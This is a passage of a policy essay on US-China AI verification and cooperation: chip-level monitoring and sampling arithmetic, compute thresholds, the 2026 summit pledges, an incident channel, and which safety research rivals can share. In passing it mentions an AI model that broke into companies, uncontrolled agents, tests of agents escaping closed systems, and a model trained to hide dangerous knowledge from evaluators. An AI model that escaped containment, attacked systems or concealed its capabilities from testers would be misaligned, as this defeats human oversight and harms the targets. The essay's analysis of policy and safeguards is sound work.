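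### What could one side hide from the other?

Some violations of an AI agreement would be easy to see from space, and others would leave almost no trace.

| Possible violation | What outsiders might notice without inspectors |
|---|---|
| Building a large undeclared data centre | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment |
| Using a declared data centre for a banned training run | Very little, since serving customers uses the same chips |
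| Spreading a run over many small sites | Perhaps heavy data traffic between them |
| Skipping an agreed safety test | Nothing, unless the model misbehaves or an employee talks |
| Secretly using a finished model to speed up AI research | Nothing directly, though later models may improve unusually fast |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed building software into each chip that would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about their training runs to show how they had produced the model in each snapshot. The plan also needs a chip registry, as Belfield's does.

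Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned run. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector has to check about 3,000 for the same chance. A country that expects such a check every month is unlikely to be able to hide a large run for a year.

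Inspectors also need to know which runs the rule covers. One proposal is to set a threshold for the amount of computation a run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of a Geneva security-policy centre, suggests a common threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework already use reference points near the lower figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable one.

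The table shows how long a run of each size would take if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100.

| Chips | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10.6 years | 106 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The first row shows the limit in the American chip rule of November. A data centre that stays under it would take too long to reach the threshold alone. The last row is more worrying, because a country with 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 run between two monthly inspections. If the resulting model gave the country a lasting advantage, the country would have little to fear from its rival's response. To prevent this, inspectors would need to check more often, or the chips would need a mechanism that blocks large runs without permission.

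A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years. A developer that distills a stronger model needs even less. The GCSP article therefore recommends that governments review the threshold regularly and consider what a model can do as well as how much computing power went into it.

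Chips already in data centres may lack the necessary software, and replacing them would take years. Owners could also try to tamper with the chips they hold. But the political difficulty may be greater, because each side would have to trust a device that the other might have designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. American inspectors would have as little reason to trust a Huawei chip. The two governments could instead jointly design a simpler monitoring device and let both sides take samples apart, but they would have to agree to start well before they needed it.

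American chip controls may make the problem worse over time. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can buy, because China is building its own chips. If Chinese developers stop using American chips, the United States can no longer build verification into the hardware they rely on.

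### What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. It would be the first official dialogue on AI between them under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026).

The United States and China gave their dialogue different names at the September summit in Washington. In a text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also said the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but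 calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". According to Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same conversation differently without a signed joint text.

The incident channel could matter more than the dialogue. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). But the American text doesn't specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents require its use. Berkowitz adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear what each side would have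 to tell the other.

Governments also can't use a channel to warn each other about incidents they don't know about. Google took about four months to disclose that its model had broken into three companies. If the American government learns of such an incident from a newspaper, a direct line to Beijing will not get the warning there any sooner. The channel will work better if each country first requires its own developers to report incidents quickly, as China's frameworks, California and the EU already do in some form.

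On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Six days later the United States tightened its chip controls.

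Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day Trump gave his APEC speech against global regulation. According to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said in a television interview that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The exact wording is uncertain because the article comes from BigGo Finance, a news aggregator.

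Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to the Chinese summary relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The summary mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

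| Subject | American officials | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Expect to exchange best practices | Not mentioned |
| Guardrails | A minimum would be good | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans take part in major military decisions | AI in general stays under human control |
| Limits on development | None announced | None announced |
| Verification | None announced | None announced |

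The American column depends on speeches and interviews. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had still not published an account a day after the meeting. The Chinese summary may leave out things the presidents discussed, so the absence of Bessent's claim doesn't prove him wrong. But it would be hard to hold one side to a promise that only the other has described.

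The military pledge would go further than the nuclear pledge of 2024, which China made only after months of reported reluctance, according to GZERO Media. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or might approve an operation once and let an AI system choose hundreds of targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also finds that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. In a fast battle, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so each country has a reason to interpret the pledge loosely.

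Keohane would see some value in these regular meetings, and analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups from the September summit could stop disputes from escalating. But so far the two countries have agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other, which requires little restraint from either. These steps are therefore little evidence of whether the two could lead together on a limit.

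The G20 summit near Miami is on 14 and 15 December (TASR, 2026, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*), and Trump and Xi may meet again there. In July, sources said the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). AI safety will have to compete for time with tariffs, because the trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China has also threatened countermeasures against the chip rule, and a quarrel over chips could end the safety talks.

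### Which safety work can rivals share?

Rivals have sometimes shared a safety measure because each was safer if the other had it too. In the early 1960s American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The locks made an unauthorised launch less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest judging AI safety research by how far sharing it would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Research on verification poses fairly little risk on all three counts. Each side needs to understand the equipment anyway, and a monitoring device doesn't make anyone's model more capable. The main danger is that one side finds a weakness in the design and keeps it secret.

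Some parts of testing are safer to share than others. American and Chinese researchers could agree on how to set up a test of whether an agent escapes from a closed computer system, how many times to run it and how to report the result, while learning little about each other's models. But a list of questions for testing knowledge of biological weapons might show an attacker what to look for, and a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to hide what it knows. Bessent's proposed exchange of "best practices" could therefore cover the test methods and leave out the questions.

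The United States and China both want to stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but a developer that explains its information security to a rival government may help that government break in. Cooperating on ways to make models follow instructions is difficult for a different reason: the same work makes models more useful, including for military purposes.

Common definitions may be the easiest place to begin. The GCSP article argues that governments already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It suggests a shared definition of a serious incident, covering events such as the theft of a model or a harmful autonomous cyberattack, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. If the United States and China adopted this definition, it would answer some questions that their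 own texts leave open about the incident channel. The article may be too optimistic about how far countries agree, because naming the same danger doesn't commit them to the same precautions.

### Could other countries lead without them?

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced models. The founders included the United States but not China. One of the network's first projects was a joint test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to learn how institutes in different countries could get comparable results.

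The network doesn't need a leading state for this kind of work, because many countries may be willing to provide a cheap public good on their own. Suppose shared testing software is worth 100 to all countries together and costs 2 to write. A country that receives 5 percent of the benefit gains 5, so it will pay for the software alone and let everyone else use it. Britain has done something like this with Inspect, the testing software that its institute wrote and gives away.

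Most of the institutes, however, can't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails their tests. The EU's AI Office is the main exception. Many also rely on developers to give them access to models before release, and the United States has shown that it can restrict foreign access to American models.

A coalition that wanted to limit AI development would need much more, because it would have to be able to make American and Chinese developers restrain themselves. Its members might well gain enough in total to cover the cost. If eight countries each receive 6 percent of a benefit of 100, they gain 48 together, more than the cost of 30 in the earlier example. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 3.75 and come out 2.25 ahead. But the limit depends on the developers' restraint, which the coalition can't buy for 30.

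The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have leverage because advanced chips depend on ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory companies. If their governments restricted supply together, developers everywhere would struggle to expand. Developers' existing chips would still work, so the pressure would build slowly. Britain could regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. France and other EU members could threaten to exclude developers from the European market.

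The countries with the strongest hold over the chip supply also depend heavily on the United States for their defence. If South Korea withheld memory chips from American developers, the United States could again cast doubt on its commitment to defend the country, as it did over the plutonium plant in the 1970s. American export law also extends to ASML and TSMC. A coalition's threat to withhold supplies would be hard to believe, because its members would lose valuable exports and gain no safety if the threat failed.

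China is building a coalition of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. These partnerships could spread safety standards, but they could also leave fewer countries willing to put pressure on Beijing. Together, the middle-sized countries seem to meet the small-group condition for testing methods and perhaps for incident reports. They don't meet it for limits on development as long as both large powers are unwilling.

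A coalition of other countries could still make it easier for the two powers to agree. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, much of the technical work was already done. Countries with good engineers and no frontier developer to protect could likewise work out how to monitor AI chips, and might supply inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing would accept.

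### Does agreement need a crisis more than a leader?

Chatham House argues that a crisis is more likely than a leading state to bring governments to an agreement on AI. Many precedents support this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that summer they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Oil spills, bank failures and India's nuclear test also led governments to adopt new rules.

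But these examples include only crises that ended in agreement. The Great Depression, Kindleberger's main case, brought higher tariffs and competing devaluations. A crisis can also persuade governments that they need a rule without settling who will bear the burden of it. The Basel Committee followed the Herstatt failure within months, but its capital rule came another 13 years later, after pressure from the United States and Britain.

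The AI break-ins of 2026 offer modest support for Chatham House's argument. The two governments announced their incident channel about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent had named uncontrolled agents as one of its subjects. However, they had already agreed to hold an AI dialogue in May, before the attack, so the crisis probably influenced what they discussed more than whether they talked. It also hasn't led them to announce any limits. The damage may have been too small to frighten them, in which case a worse accident might do more.

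A worse accident could also make the two countries less willing to cooperate. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If a major attack seemed to come from the other country's model, either government might conclude that it needed to move faster. Cooperation would depend partly on whether they could quickly establish what had happened, which is what a working incident channel is for.

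In the model of two rivals, a crisis increases what each thinks it would gain from cooperation, but doesn't help either detect cheating sooner. Frightened governments might sign a limit on AI training within weeks. If they could not yet check what the chips in each other's data centres had been used for, each would soon have to decide whether to trust the other without proof.
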